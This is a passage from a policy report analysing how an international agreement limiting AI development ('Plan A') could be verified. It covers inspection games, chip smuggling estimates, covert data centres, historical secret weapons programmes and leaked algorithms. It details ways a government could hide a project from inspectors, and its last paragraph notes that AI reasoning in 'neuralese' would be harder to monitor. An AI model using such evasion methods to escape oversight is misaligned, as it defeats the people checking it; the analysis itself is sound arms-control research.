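- The other side cheats 10 per cent of the time, since an inspection that costs 1 then prevents an expected harm of 1.

If the penalty triples to 15, an inspection rate of 25 per cent is enough to make the other side indifferent between cheating and complying, so the inspector inspects half as often. The other side still cheats 10 per cent of the time, because inspections cost the same and prevent the same harm as before. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) showed that this holds under a wide range of conditions, and concluded that reducing crime requires changing the police's payoffs. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection would cut cheating to 5 per cent.

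In the single-state condition, a heavier penalty always made cheating less attractive because the detection rate stayed the same. The result is different here because the inspector inspects less when the penalty rises.

Real inspectors may not reduce their inspections as precisely as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, used laboratory experiments to argue that harsher punishment deters crime because people anticipate one another's reasoning only to a limited degree. Governments have staff whose job is to anticipate rivals, so they might come closer to the theory than experimental subjects do. The theoretical result also assumes that the penalty matters only to the country that cheats. If sanctions or sabotage would also make the inspecting country safer, catching a cheat might be worth 20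 to it instead of 10, and cheating would drop to 5 per cent.

### Announcing the inspection rate

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector can do much better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose the inspector in the one-period game, with the original penalty of 5, announces a rate of 51 per cent and keeps to it. Cheating now brings a small expected loss, so the other side complies every time. The inspector loses an average of 0.51 per period from inspections, compared with 1 from inspections and undetected cheating when both sides chose simultaneously. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because with a penalty of 15 a rate of 26 per cent is enough.

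The commitment to inspect has to be believable. Once the other side complies, every inspection finds nothing, and it becomes harder to justify paying for them. If the rival expects the inspector to give in to pressure to stop, the game goes back to the version in which both sides choose at the same time. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency and use a public randomising device to decide when inspections happen. A fixed quota of visits would be worse, because in his model the other side complies while inspections remain and cheats once the inspector has used them up.

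In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) consider this kind of leadership a natural fit for inspections. Another advantage for an AI agreement is that announcing how often inspectors will come doesn't reveal where they will look. But leadership works best for declared data centres. Intelligence agencies have to find the undeclared ones, and while a government can promise to search hard for them, its rival has no good way to check how hard it is searching.

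The record of arms control gives some support to the more hopeful model. According to the textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership*, inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. But nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed, and *Inspection games in arms control* lists the perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea among the problems that have occupied the field since 1985. These simple models also leave out false alarms, which could make a compliant government appear to be cheating.

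### Repeated play, and a victory that ends it

The US and China would choose between complying and cheating year after year, and this repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each side complies until it sees the other cheat, then cheats forever, and that cheating becomes visible after a year. Under the payoffs in the first table, which has no inspectors, a government that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 this year, but 2 instead of 4 in every later year. It does better to comply as long as it values a payoff next year more than a third as much as the same payoff this year.

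Whether both sides prefer to comply at the same time depends on their agreeing about what counts as cheating and what happens after it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for leaving too many decisions to bargaining and threats between the two leaders, when an agreement is supposed to limit what they can bargain about. If any dispute can reopen the whole deal, a government has less reason to give up an advantage now to preserve the agreement.

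A worse problem arises if a single success can end the game, because the threat to retaliate next year does not deter a government that expects its rival to be powerless by then. Suppose a government values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, and that permanent compliance is worth 40 in total, while cheating for a year and losing the agreement is worth 23. The prospect of losing the agreement is then enough to make the government comply. But if a year of cheating also had a 10 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence that settles the contest for good and is worth 200 to its owner, cheating would be the better choice.

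A known end date also undermines compliance in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would cheat in the final year, since they have no future cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they would also cheat in the year before, and so on back to the first year. This doesn't happen in a trust dilemma, because each side prefers to comply if the other does, even in the final year. So detection good enough to make compliance safe for a single year matters more than the promise of a long relationship, especially if either side expects the agreement to lapse.

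A secret project would probably need years of hidden work to achieve decisive success, which gives the other side time to react. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections using a "critical time", the longest a violation can go unnoticed before the agreement fails in its purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) evaluates agreements by how much defecting first would improve a side's chance of winning the race. If the other side notices the defection and can leave the agreement at once, the defector has little time to build a lead. Repeated play therefore still helps sustain compliance, as long as the other side would discover a secret project well before it is finished.

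Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the time a secret project needs to catch up could shrink. In his game, two countries pause AI development and each pays to monitor the other. They can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster each year. In his main example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began a secret project at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later.

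A shorter response time requires more monitoring. In the example, monitoring becomes too costly once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The pause can last 25.5 months if both countries also make verified commitments to safety research, which raise the value of cooperating. Without those commitments, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. All of these pauses are shorter than the five years intended under Plan A.

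Gan takes several of his inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and assumes the payoffs, so the dates are illustrative and could easily be wrong by years. They still show that two governments could have good reasons to comply when a pause begins and lose them later, even if neither has cheated or come to distrust the other.

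## How large a project could be hidden, and how likely is it to be found?

The examples so far mostly used a detection rate of 0.2 a year to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody has measured the real rate, but it probably depends a lot on the project's size. Ten thousand chips fit in a warehouse, while a million H100s use more electricity than most power stations produce. A government that wants a faster project therefore has to build one that is easier to notice.

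### How many chips could go missing

The AI Futures Project has published several figures on hidden AI projects, which measure different things. The best known is the 98.5 per cent of existing chips that the United States and China could trace under Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, investigators would trace the chips outside giant data centres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in data centres large enough to declare. The untraced 1.5 per cent is not the size of a covert project, because some of those chips would probably belong to universities, bankrupt start-ups and other owners who have nothing to hide but keep poor records.

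For deliberate cheating, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could collect between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval). The group assumes that the US enforces the rules competently, and counts only what China could take without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might still strongly suspect a project of this size.

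The group's median estimate is that a secret project would have about 1.5 million H100e, before adjusting for the chance that the other side finds it. That is about 0.75 per cent of the roughly 200 million H100e that exist worldwide at the start of 2029 in the scenario. In the branch where China cheats, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent. This is a third of what the group expects a competent cheat to get, so the branch does not show a worst case.

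A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that a covert project under a halt agreement might have 10,000 to 500,000 H100e. That is much lower than the AI Futures Project's range in absolute terms, but an agreement reached soon would also start with far fewer chips in existence. As a share of the about 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, it would be 0.05 to 2.5 per cent, a wider range than the AI Futures Project's, with a higher upper end.

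All of these are judgements about a search that no government has tried. The best evidence about real behaviour comes from smuggling.

### What smugglers have already managed

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to a total of about 2.8 million H100e of AI computing power, including what Chinese companies rent through the cloud.

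Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made its estimate in two ways. The first starts from the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100e in total. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed it on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on many of these allegations, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

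Epoch AI then scales up its estimate to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips have come to light (one of its own notes gives 10 to 60), with a median of about 25 per cent. This is a share of chips, not a yearly detection rate like those used earlier. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about a quarter of cases) and corporate fraud (about a third). After a discount for false or overstated allegations, this method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

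The second estimate starts from reporters' counts of vendors selling smuggled chips in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the volume each might handle (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is about 700,000. The two estimates should agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap anyway.

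Smugglers seem to have moved 3 per cent of the world's chips, more than the 1.4 per cent at the top of the AI Futures Project's range for deliberate diversion. The comparison is not quite fair, because the smugglers had about three years and were evading only one country's export controls. Selling the chips inside China is legal. An agreement would add Chinese enforcement, though a government that wanted to cheat would only pretend to enforce it. The smuggled chips also went to many separate buyers, who would notice a covert project gathering them up, as it would have to do.

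A Chinese government that wanted a hidden cluster might not need to smuggle in more chips. It could declare most of the chips already in the country and hold back some whose paper trail ends at a shell company. The smuggled chips in China in 2025 would make up only about 0.3 per cent of the world's computing power by 2029, but if they all still worked, there would be more of them than the covert project has in the scenario.

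| Source | What the figure counts | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, for the AI Futures Project | Existing chips that inspectors fail to trace | 1.5% of the total | Forecast of a search through data centres and sales records |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert in the year before the deal without giving clear proof | 0.1–1.4% of the total | Forecast that assumes competence on both sides |
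| The same | Covert project before any allowance for discovery | 1.5 million H100e | Median estimate |
| The same | Covert project in the Chinese cheating branch | 500,000 H100e | Assumption in a story |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Covert project under a halt | 10,000–500,000 H100e | One researcher's guess |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million H100e | Model built on indictments and press reports |

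### Following the chips

Under an agreement, inspectors have to check that declared data centres are doing only what their owners report and that nobody is using chips elsewhere. For the first task, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes hardware changes that would let inspectors monitor what AI chips are used for. Much of this equipment has yet to be built or tested against a government determined to defeat it. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring system for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready.

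For the second job, inspectors start by comparing the chips that a factory made with the chips that its customers can show them on request, and they investigate any gap. For example, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, but it needs an explanation.

Smugglers try to prevent chips from being traced from factory to user. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) reports that Chinese sellers use overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. American officials have responded by hiding location trackers in shipments they consider likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report retold in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Has Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips*. A tracker works only until someone finds it, but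 having to open and search every server slows smugglers down and means they need more helpers.

Physical checks can fail too. One broker's order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. The inspectors apparently checked only that the equipment was properly installed, not whether it should have been there.

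A successful diversion of chips may still be discovered later. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Any broker or freight agent who helped supply a covert project could talk long after the chips arrived, although by then the project might be nearly finished.

A government also has options that a smuggler lacks, because it controls the factories on its own soil. Chipmakers discard many faulty chips, so a factory could report working ones as scrap. This becomes difficult once foreign auditors are at the production line, so the best time to do it is before the auditors arrive. For much the same reason, the AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hide assumes that the effort starts a year before the deal. Long negotiations would give a cheating government more time to stockpile chips.

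### Buildings, electricity and people

A covert project also has to house and power its chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Ten thousand would use about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories. Half a million would use about 700 megawatts, as much as a large aluminium smelter, and 1.5 million would use about 2.1 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project in 2030 might need half as much electricity or less, but a cluster of this size would still be one of the largest electricity users in its region.

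Satellites can photograph the construction site, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. A careful government would try to give all of these an innocent explanation. In the AI Futures Project's Chinese cheating branch, the covert programme sits under a hydroelectric dam, which can supply it with power without using the public grid, and the river can carry away the heat. A government might also close a smelter and secretly use its power connection, so that the site would look roughly the same in satellite images as it had before.

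*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes looking for hidden data centres the way banks look for money laundering (AML is short for anti-money-laundering), by combining many pieces of information that mean little alone. A purchase of electrical transformers, a planning application and a burst of hiring might together point to one site. The author's acquaintances in Ukraine have built a tool that searches the government's procurement records to estimate how much computing power the country has. The approach should work well against a company that cuts corners, but less well against a defence ministry, which doesn't publish its tenders.

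Missing researchers are probably harder to explain away than buildings. Frontier AI research depends heavily on perhaps a few hundred researchers in each country, and other researchers know most of them by name. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Under an agreement, each side could keep a list of the other's leading AI researchers and ask to meet any who had disappeared from public view. Plan A would make these absences easier to notice because it requires AI research to be public, so an expert who published nothing for three years would stand out.

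A government could get around the list by recruiting graduates who had never published anything, though it would lose some talent, or by letting famous researchers keep their public jobs and consulting them in the evenings. It would then depend on all of them keeping quiet. The halt agreement's interviews and whistleblowing could expose the project if one of them talked, and both work better if a researcher who talks can count on a safe place to live afterwards. An American whistleblower could also go to a newspaper, so whistleblowing probably threatens an American project more than a Chinese one.

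Intelligence agencies can recruit the same people without an agreement, and can break into computers and listen to communications. They are the only channel that does not depend on the suspect's cooperation. How much they find is secret, so their contribution is almost impossible to quantify.

Under Plan A, monitors would check what people use the best lawful AI systems for, a way of detecting violations that older arms agreements never had. A covert team would want to use those systems to speed up its research, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would have great difficulty doing so unnoticed. Customers' conversations are supposed to stay private from other people, so software would have to do most of the checking. The monitors would also have to distinguish a covert team from the many lawful researchers asking similar questions.

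### Adding up the risks

If the channels work independently, their detection rates add up. Suppose sales records, power use, people and intelligence would each expose a project at a rate of 0.05 a year. Together they give the rate of 0.2 used earlier, which leaves the project a 14 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years, compared with 61 per cent if there were only one channel. But the channels are not fully independent. A good cover story can fool the satellite analyst and the inspector at once, and an informant's tip can make both look again.

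The risk of discovery is also unlikely to be constant, and may be highest at the start, because diverting chips involves outsiders and leaves records. Suppose a project has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered while the state gathers its chips, and then faces a rate of only 0.1 a year. A two-year project would have a 57 per cent chance of staying hidden, compared with 67 per cent at a constant rate of 0.2 a year. A ten-year project would have a 26 per cent chance, compared with 14 per cent. If detection happens mainly at the start, short projects are therefore more likely to be found than the constant rate suggests, and long ones less likely.

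### Spreading a project over many sites

A government could scatter its chips over many small data centres instead of building one large one, but this would make training harder. During an ordinary training run, each group of chips works on different data and calculates how the model should change. At every step, all the groups exchange their results to keep their copies of the model identical.

For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one exchange might transfer two terabytes of data. This would take about 27 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the chips compute for ten seconds between exchanges, they would spend more than 99 per cent of their time waiting.

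However, the sites can exchange their results less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small models with eight groups, this cut communication about 500-fold without making the model worse. In the example above, an exchange every 500 steps would make the run only about a third longer. The method may work less well with larger models or more sites. AI research also includes many small experiments that need no connection between sites.

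Half a million H100s divided over 100 sites would draw about 7 megawatts per site. Satellites would be of little use in finding them, because thousands of ordinary buildings use that much power. Inspectors would have to rely more on sales records and human sources. An agreement that requires only large data centres to register would miss every site.

But scattering also gives the other side more chances to find the project. If the discovery of any one site exposes the violation, the detection rate for the project is the sum of the rates for the sites. A hundred sites with a detection rate of 0.002 a year each have a combined rate of 0.2. Splitting one large site into a hundred therefore helps only if each small site has less than a hundredth of the large site's detection rate. That may be true of detection by satellite, but it is less likely for detection through the people involved, since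 every site needs technicians, guards and a local official who has agreed not to ask questions.

Finding one site might not lead inspectors to the others, because a government could keep each site's staff from knowing where the other sites are. The discovery would then prove that the government had cheated but leave 99 per cent of the chips hidden. A state that fears punishment would find this nearly as bad as losing all the chips, but one that mainly wants the finished system may accept it, especially if it can blame a rogue company for the site that was found.

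### How long secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

Several governments have run large secret weapons programmes after signing treaties, and the dates of some are fairly well known. Starting dates in the table are approximate, and a programme counts as exposed when another government or the public had strong evidence of it.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
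| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after a lost war |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor near Deir ez-Zor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |

Five discoveries in 36 years of hiding is a rate of about 0.14 a year, somewhat below the 0.2 used earlier. At that rate, a ten-year project has a 25 per cent chance of staying hidden.

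The list leaves out any programme that nobody ever found, so the true rate is probably lower. Iraq's case also makes inspections look more effective than they were. International inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear site in the 1980s and saw the declared buildings, while secret work went on in others nearby. They learned the truth only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers. Excluding that discovery but keeping Iraq's nine years in the total lowers the rate to 0.11. Adding one hypothetical programme that ran undetected for 20 years lowers it to 0.07, and a ten-year project would then have about an even chance of staying hidden.

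How long a project stayed hidden also depends on when the count starts. Iran began working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in about 1985. If we count from then, its programme stayed hidden for 17 years rather than two. The short periods for Natanz and Fordow measure how long a large building stayed secret, which is the better comparison for a big data centre. The 17-year period is closer to the case of a small research team that has not yet gathered many chips.

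Suspicion often came long before proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The United States soon suspected a forbidden weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and many Western scientists found this believable. The full scale of the programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain ten years later. American analysts likewise saw the Syrian building in satellite pictures before they knew it was a reactor. They became confident after Israel obtained photographs taken inside it.

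Biopreparat also suggests that the staff of a secret programme can keep quiet about it. It employed perhaps 30,000 people at its height. Assuming it employed that many throughout, there was about one defection as revealing as Pasechnik's per 500,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a covert AI project with 500 staff would have about a 1 per cent chance of a similar defection in ten years.

This is surely too low for an AI project. Most of Biopreparat's staff could not travel abroad, and many knew only their own part of the work, while 500 AI researchers would mostly understand what they were building, and some might be afraid of it. If they were a hundred times as likely to talk, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be about 65 per cent. Whistleblowers could therefore be almost useless or the best means of detection available, depending on how much the researchers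 fear what they are building and whether they can leave the country.

An AI project might be easier or harder to find than these programmes. An AI agreement would allow more intrusive inspections than the Soviet Union or Iraq accepted at the time, and commercial satellites now photograph most of the world every day. But a hidden data centre looks much like a lawful one, while a plutonium reactor is suspicious in itself, and a data centre leaves no trace like the enriched uranium particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab.

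The record is more encouraging on timing, because only the Soviet programme produced usable weapons before it was exposed. When the others were found, Iraq had no bomb, Syria's reactor had not started, and neither Iranian plant was enriching uranium yet. A covert project can therefore stay hidden for years and still fail, for example if it needs ten years and is found after six.

### The ten per cent estimate

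The AI Futures Project estimates around a 10 per cent chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI, the level of top human experts, undetected before 2040. It estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement dissolves or decays badly by then, so the group is much more worried about that than about a secret project succeeding while the agreement lasts.

The 10 per cent is the chance that a project both stays hidden and is fast enough, so the detection rate behind it is hard to recover. If a hidden project had an even chance of reaching TED-AI within ten years, its chance of staying hidden would be 20 per cent, which implies a detection rate of 0.16 a year. If it had only a one-in-five chance of being that fast, its chance of staying hidden would be 50 per cent and the detection rate 0.07 a year. The weapons programmes are consistent with either rate, so they do not contradict the group's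 estimate. The estimate could still be wrong by a wide margin if hidden projects are faster than the group expects.

Suppose a hidden project were certain to reach TED-AI in ten years. At the annual detection rate of 0.14 from the five programmes, it would have a 25 per cent chance of succeeding undetected. At a rate of 0.07, the chance would be about half. On the historical record, detection alone does not reduce the risk to 10 per cent. Reaching that level also depends on a shortage of chips slowing the project down.

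The group also expects inspectors to improve. In its scenario, the two governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and monitoring technology that can check what a data centre is doing without revealing its secrets. Even without these, the group thinks the other side would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e, though it is less sure. The lie detectors are the weakest part of this scenario. Present-day polygraphs are notoriously unreliable, and a government that expected a good test would make sure that the officials who take it know nothing about a covert project.

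The group has asked other researchers to improve the analysis. Given the disagreements among its members, the 10 per cent is best treated as a considered guess by people who have thought about the question longer than almost anyone else. The estimate also applies only to an agreement that begins around 2030 and is competently enforced. A halt meant to last decades would give a covert project far more time, and at a constant detection rate of 0.14 a year, only about 6 per cent of projects would stay hidden for 20 years.

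### Whether AI helps the hider or the seeker

The detection rate may change as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between the technologies that help a state build a secret nuclear programme and those that help others detect it. AI improves the first kind slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Detection improves in steps, as governments pay for new satellites or inspection systems. When the period of fast improvement falls between two steps, detection becomes much less certain. Allison and Herzog warn that better detection may eventually not be enough, and that governments would then have to control the enabling technologies.

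These are simulations, and the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the two curves. If governments could upgrade their detection as smoothly as AI improves, the dangerous gaps would be smaller. The argument also applies only partly to covert AI projects, because an AI agreement would already control chips, the main enabling technology. Better algorithms are harder to control, and they make a project easier to hide. If they cut the chips it needs from 500,000 H100e to 50,000, it uses a tenth of the electricity and leaves a tenth of the gap in the sales records.

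AI also helps the inspectors. It can go through every satellite picture and procurement notice in a country, while human analysts have to choose a few. Under Plan A, both governments would have lawful AI systems and far more chips to run them on than any covert project, so the inspectors should have the advantage.

AI may help a secret project most by replacing people. A covert project that needs 300 researchers today might need only 30 once AI systems can do most of the research. If each researcher is as likely to talk as before, the risk of exposure from inside the team falls by 90%. A government could also staff a team that small entirely with people whose loyalty it has tested for years.

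## Could lawful projects stay ahead of a hidden one?

Judging by past secret weapons programmes, a covert project that needs ten years has a 25% to 50% chance of staying hidden. Plan A therefore also tries to ensure that any project that stays hidden finishes too late to matter. Whether that works depends on how much such a project can achieve with few chips and other people's ideas.

### Growth that a cheat cannot copy

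Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by finding algorithms that get more ability out of the same computing power. A hidden project can copy a new algorithm as soon as it is published or leaked, but it would still need its own chips to run it. Under Plan A, lawful companies therefore improve their AI mainly by adding chips, while the two governments hold back new algorithms.

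In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The covert project in the Chinese cheating branch has about 500,000, so lawful research has about 200 times as much computing power. This gap matters for whether a hidden project can keep up with lawful AI. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors writes that even a very competent cheat would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading labs had before the deal. That gap matters for how long a hidden project would need to do what a leading lab was about to do anyway.

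One reader estimates that the hidden project in this branch reaches TED-AI, the level of top human experts, in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. Lawful companies have had TED-AI since the mid-2030s. A government that secretly built its own would run copies on half a million chips, while everyone else ran equally good systems on hundreds of millions.

Lawful companies could lose their lead to a hidden superintelligence project, because they have to stop at TED-AI until both governments agree that going further is safe. While they wait, the hidden project catches up. In the main scenario the wait ends in 2040, about four years before the hidden project would finish. If the safety work took until 2050, a hidden project on the same timetable would build superintelligence first, so Plan A can rely on outpacing only if the safety work is finished in time.

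### Whether one year of work can take fourteen

The same reader found the timetable baffling. The agreement takes full effect in early 2030, and in the branch where the countries keep racing, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years for the one remaining year of work when lawful researchers would be publishing nearly every new insight.

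The authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have very little of it. They acknowledged that algorithms would leak, and said this was one of the main reasons for relying on chips instead.

The remaining year applies to companies that have all their chips, so a project with a thirtieth of the chips would certainly need longer. How much longer depends on how much research slows with less computing power. If speed falls in proportion to the number of chips, one year becomes 30. If a quarter of the chips still allows half the speed, one year becomes about five and a half. For one year to become 14, halving the chips would have to cut the speed by about 42 per cent. That is possible, but nobody has measured the relationship well enough to rule out a much faster project, and these estimates leave out the leaked algorithms.

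### Half a million chips can train a frontier model

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about six days on 500,000 H100s and about 290 days on 10,000. These figures come from a calculation made for this report, which again assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A single warehouse of chips could therefore train such a model in under a year, if its owner had the algorithms and the data. Later models may need more operations, but half a million chips could perform 60 times 10^26 in a year.

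So the case for outpacing has to rest on research. Before a company trains a successful model, it runs many smaller experiments, most of which fail. Once AI systems do much of the research themselves, computing power also determines how many of them can work at once. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the same piece that better algorithms had dominated recent progress, but that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This supports the case for outpacing, but it also suggests that a cheat who gets the algorithms without doing the research can skip much of the computing.

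However, some evidence suggests that a hidden project could make progress with few chips. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites early findings that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The researcher adds that many innovations still need testing at large scale before anyone can rely on them. A project with half a million chips could do much of that testing, while one with 10,000 would struggle.

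A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* wrote that in "AI 2027", an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, a fictional company used 4 × 10^28 operations, with its chips running at 30 per cent of peak speed, to produce a superhuman system called Agent-5. Half a million H100s would need about eight and a half years to do the same computation, and the 1.5 million that the group considers the median size of a covert project would need less than three. The figure comes from a story, so it isn't evidence about real superintelligence. But on these numbers, giving the project in the cheating branch 500,000 chips instead of 1.5 million accounts for more than five years of the delay.

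### How quickly leaked algorithms close the gap

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given ability needs a sixth of the computing power after one year. If lawful research continued at that rate and every improvement leaked to the hidden project, this report's second calculation suggests that better algorithms would make up for a 30-fold shortage of chips in about 1.9 years and a 200-fold shortage in about three.

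After 1.9 years, the hidden project could do with its own chips what a leading lab could do with all of its chips when the agreement began. This would not mean it had caught up with lawful companies, which would be using the same algorithms on far more chips. But it is enough to worry about, because only the lawful companies have to stay under the ceiling.

A secret project that takes 14 years is much easier to deter than one that takes three. At a detection rate of 0.2 a year, the three-year project has a 55 per cent chance of finishing undiscovered, and the 14-year project has a 6 per cent chance. If finishing always brings victory, the agreement deters the shorter project only when the government values victory at less than 0.8 times the penalty for being caught. For the longer project, the limit is about 15 times the penalty.

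Plan A proposes slowing algorithmic progress and favouring the kinds that are hard to copy. The table shows how long a hidden project would need to make up for its shortage of chips under different assumptions. If only two-thirds of progress leaks, a sixfold algorithmic improvement gives the hidden project a 3.3-fold one.

| Yearly improvement in lawful algorithms | Share that leaks | Time to offset a 30-fold shortage | Time to offset a 200-fold shortage |
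|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | All | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 6-fold | Two-thirds | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 2-fold | All | 4.9 years | 7.6 years |
| 2-fold | Two-thirds | 7.4 years | 11.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | All | 8.4 years | 13.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | Two-thirds | 12.6 years | 19.6 years |

The governments could hold back a project with a 30-fold shortage for more than a decade only if they cut progress to about 1.5-fold a year and kept a third of it from leaking. Measured in doublings, that is less than a quarter of the pace Ho and colleagues estimated.

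The table leaves out the hidden project's own discoveries, which would shorten these times, and the wear on its chips, which would lengthen them. One reader of the scenario thought that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, though good estimates are lacking. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, about a third would be left after ten years, and a 30-fold shortage would grow to 86-fold.

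### Can governments slow algorithms down?

Algorithmic progress is harder to inspect than chips, which inspectors can count. The AI Futures Project wants to limit several things through tradable permits, and *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that algorithmic progress is harder to limit this way. Another reader of Plan A imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset, which it says it used to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter, although standard tests don't show this directly, and complain that the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct the work. Regulators in other countries then have to decide whether India has broken the rules, while dealing with many other complaints. The AI Futures Project also accepts that AI safety research will probably produce better algorithms as a side effect.

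It may be easier to influence what kind of progress companies make. A new model design fits in a short paper, but a huge library of training tasks is much harder to steal. Other improvements work only on particular hardware or very large clusters. Plan A's regulators would steer companies towards improvements like these. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, leaks would help a small hidden project far less than the table assumes.

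A single large discovery could erase the lawful projects' lead. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* pointed out that a human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, though estimates for the brain vary enormously. If someone found an algorithm that used chips as efficiently as a brain uses its cells, a hidden project could run the equivalent of a million people or more.

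One author said, in answer to a similar question, that sudden breakthroughs that need little computing power have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and the author saw no reason why Plan A would make such a discovery more likely, except perhaps through advances in neuroscience. That exception could be important because, in the scenario, enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems spend years on science and medicine, and understanding the brain would be an obvious project for them.

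Lawful companies would also be held back by safety measures that a cheat could skip. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, recommends accepting "safety taxes", which means choosing a less efficient method because it is safer and using more chips to make up for it. For example, many current AI systems write out their reasoning in words that people can check. A system that reasoned in strings of numbers, known as "neuralese", might be more efficient but would be harder to monitor. If the safe methods needed ten times as much computing power, the lawful companies' 200-fold advantage would shrink to 20-fold against a cheat who used the efficient ones. But the cheat would first have to develop those methods, because lawful companies would not be working on them.

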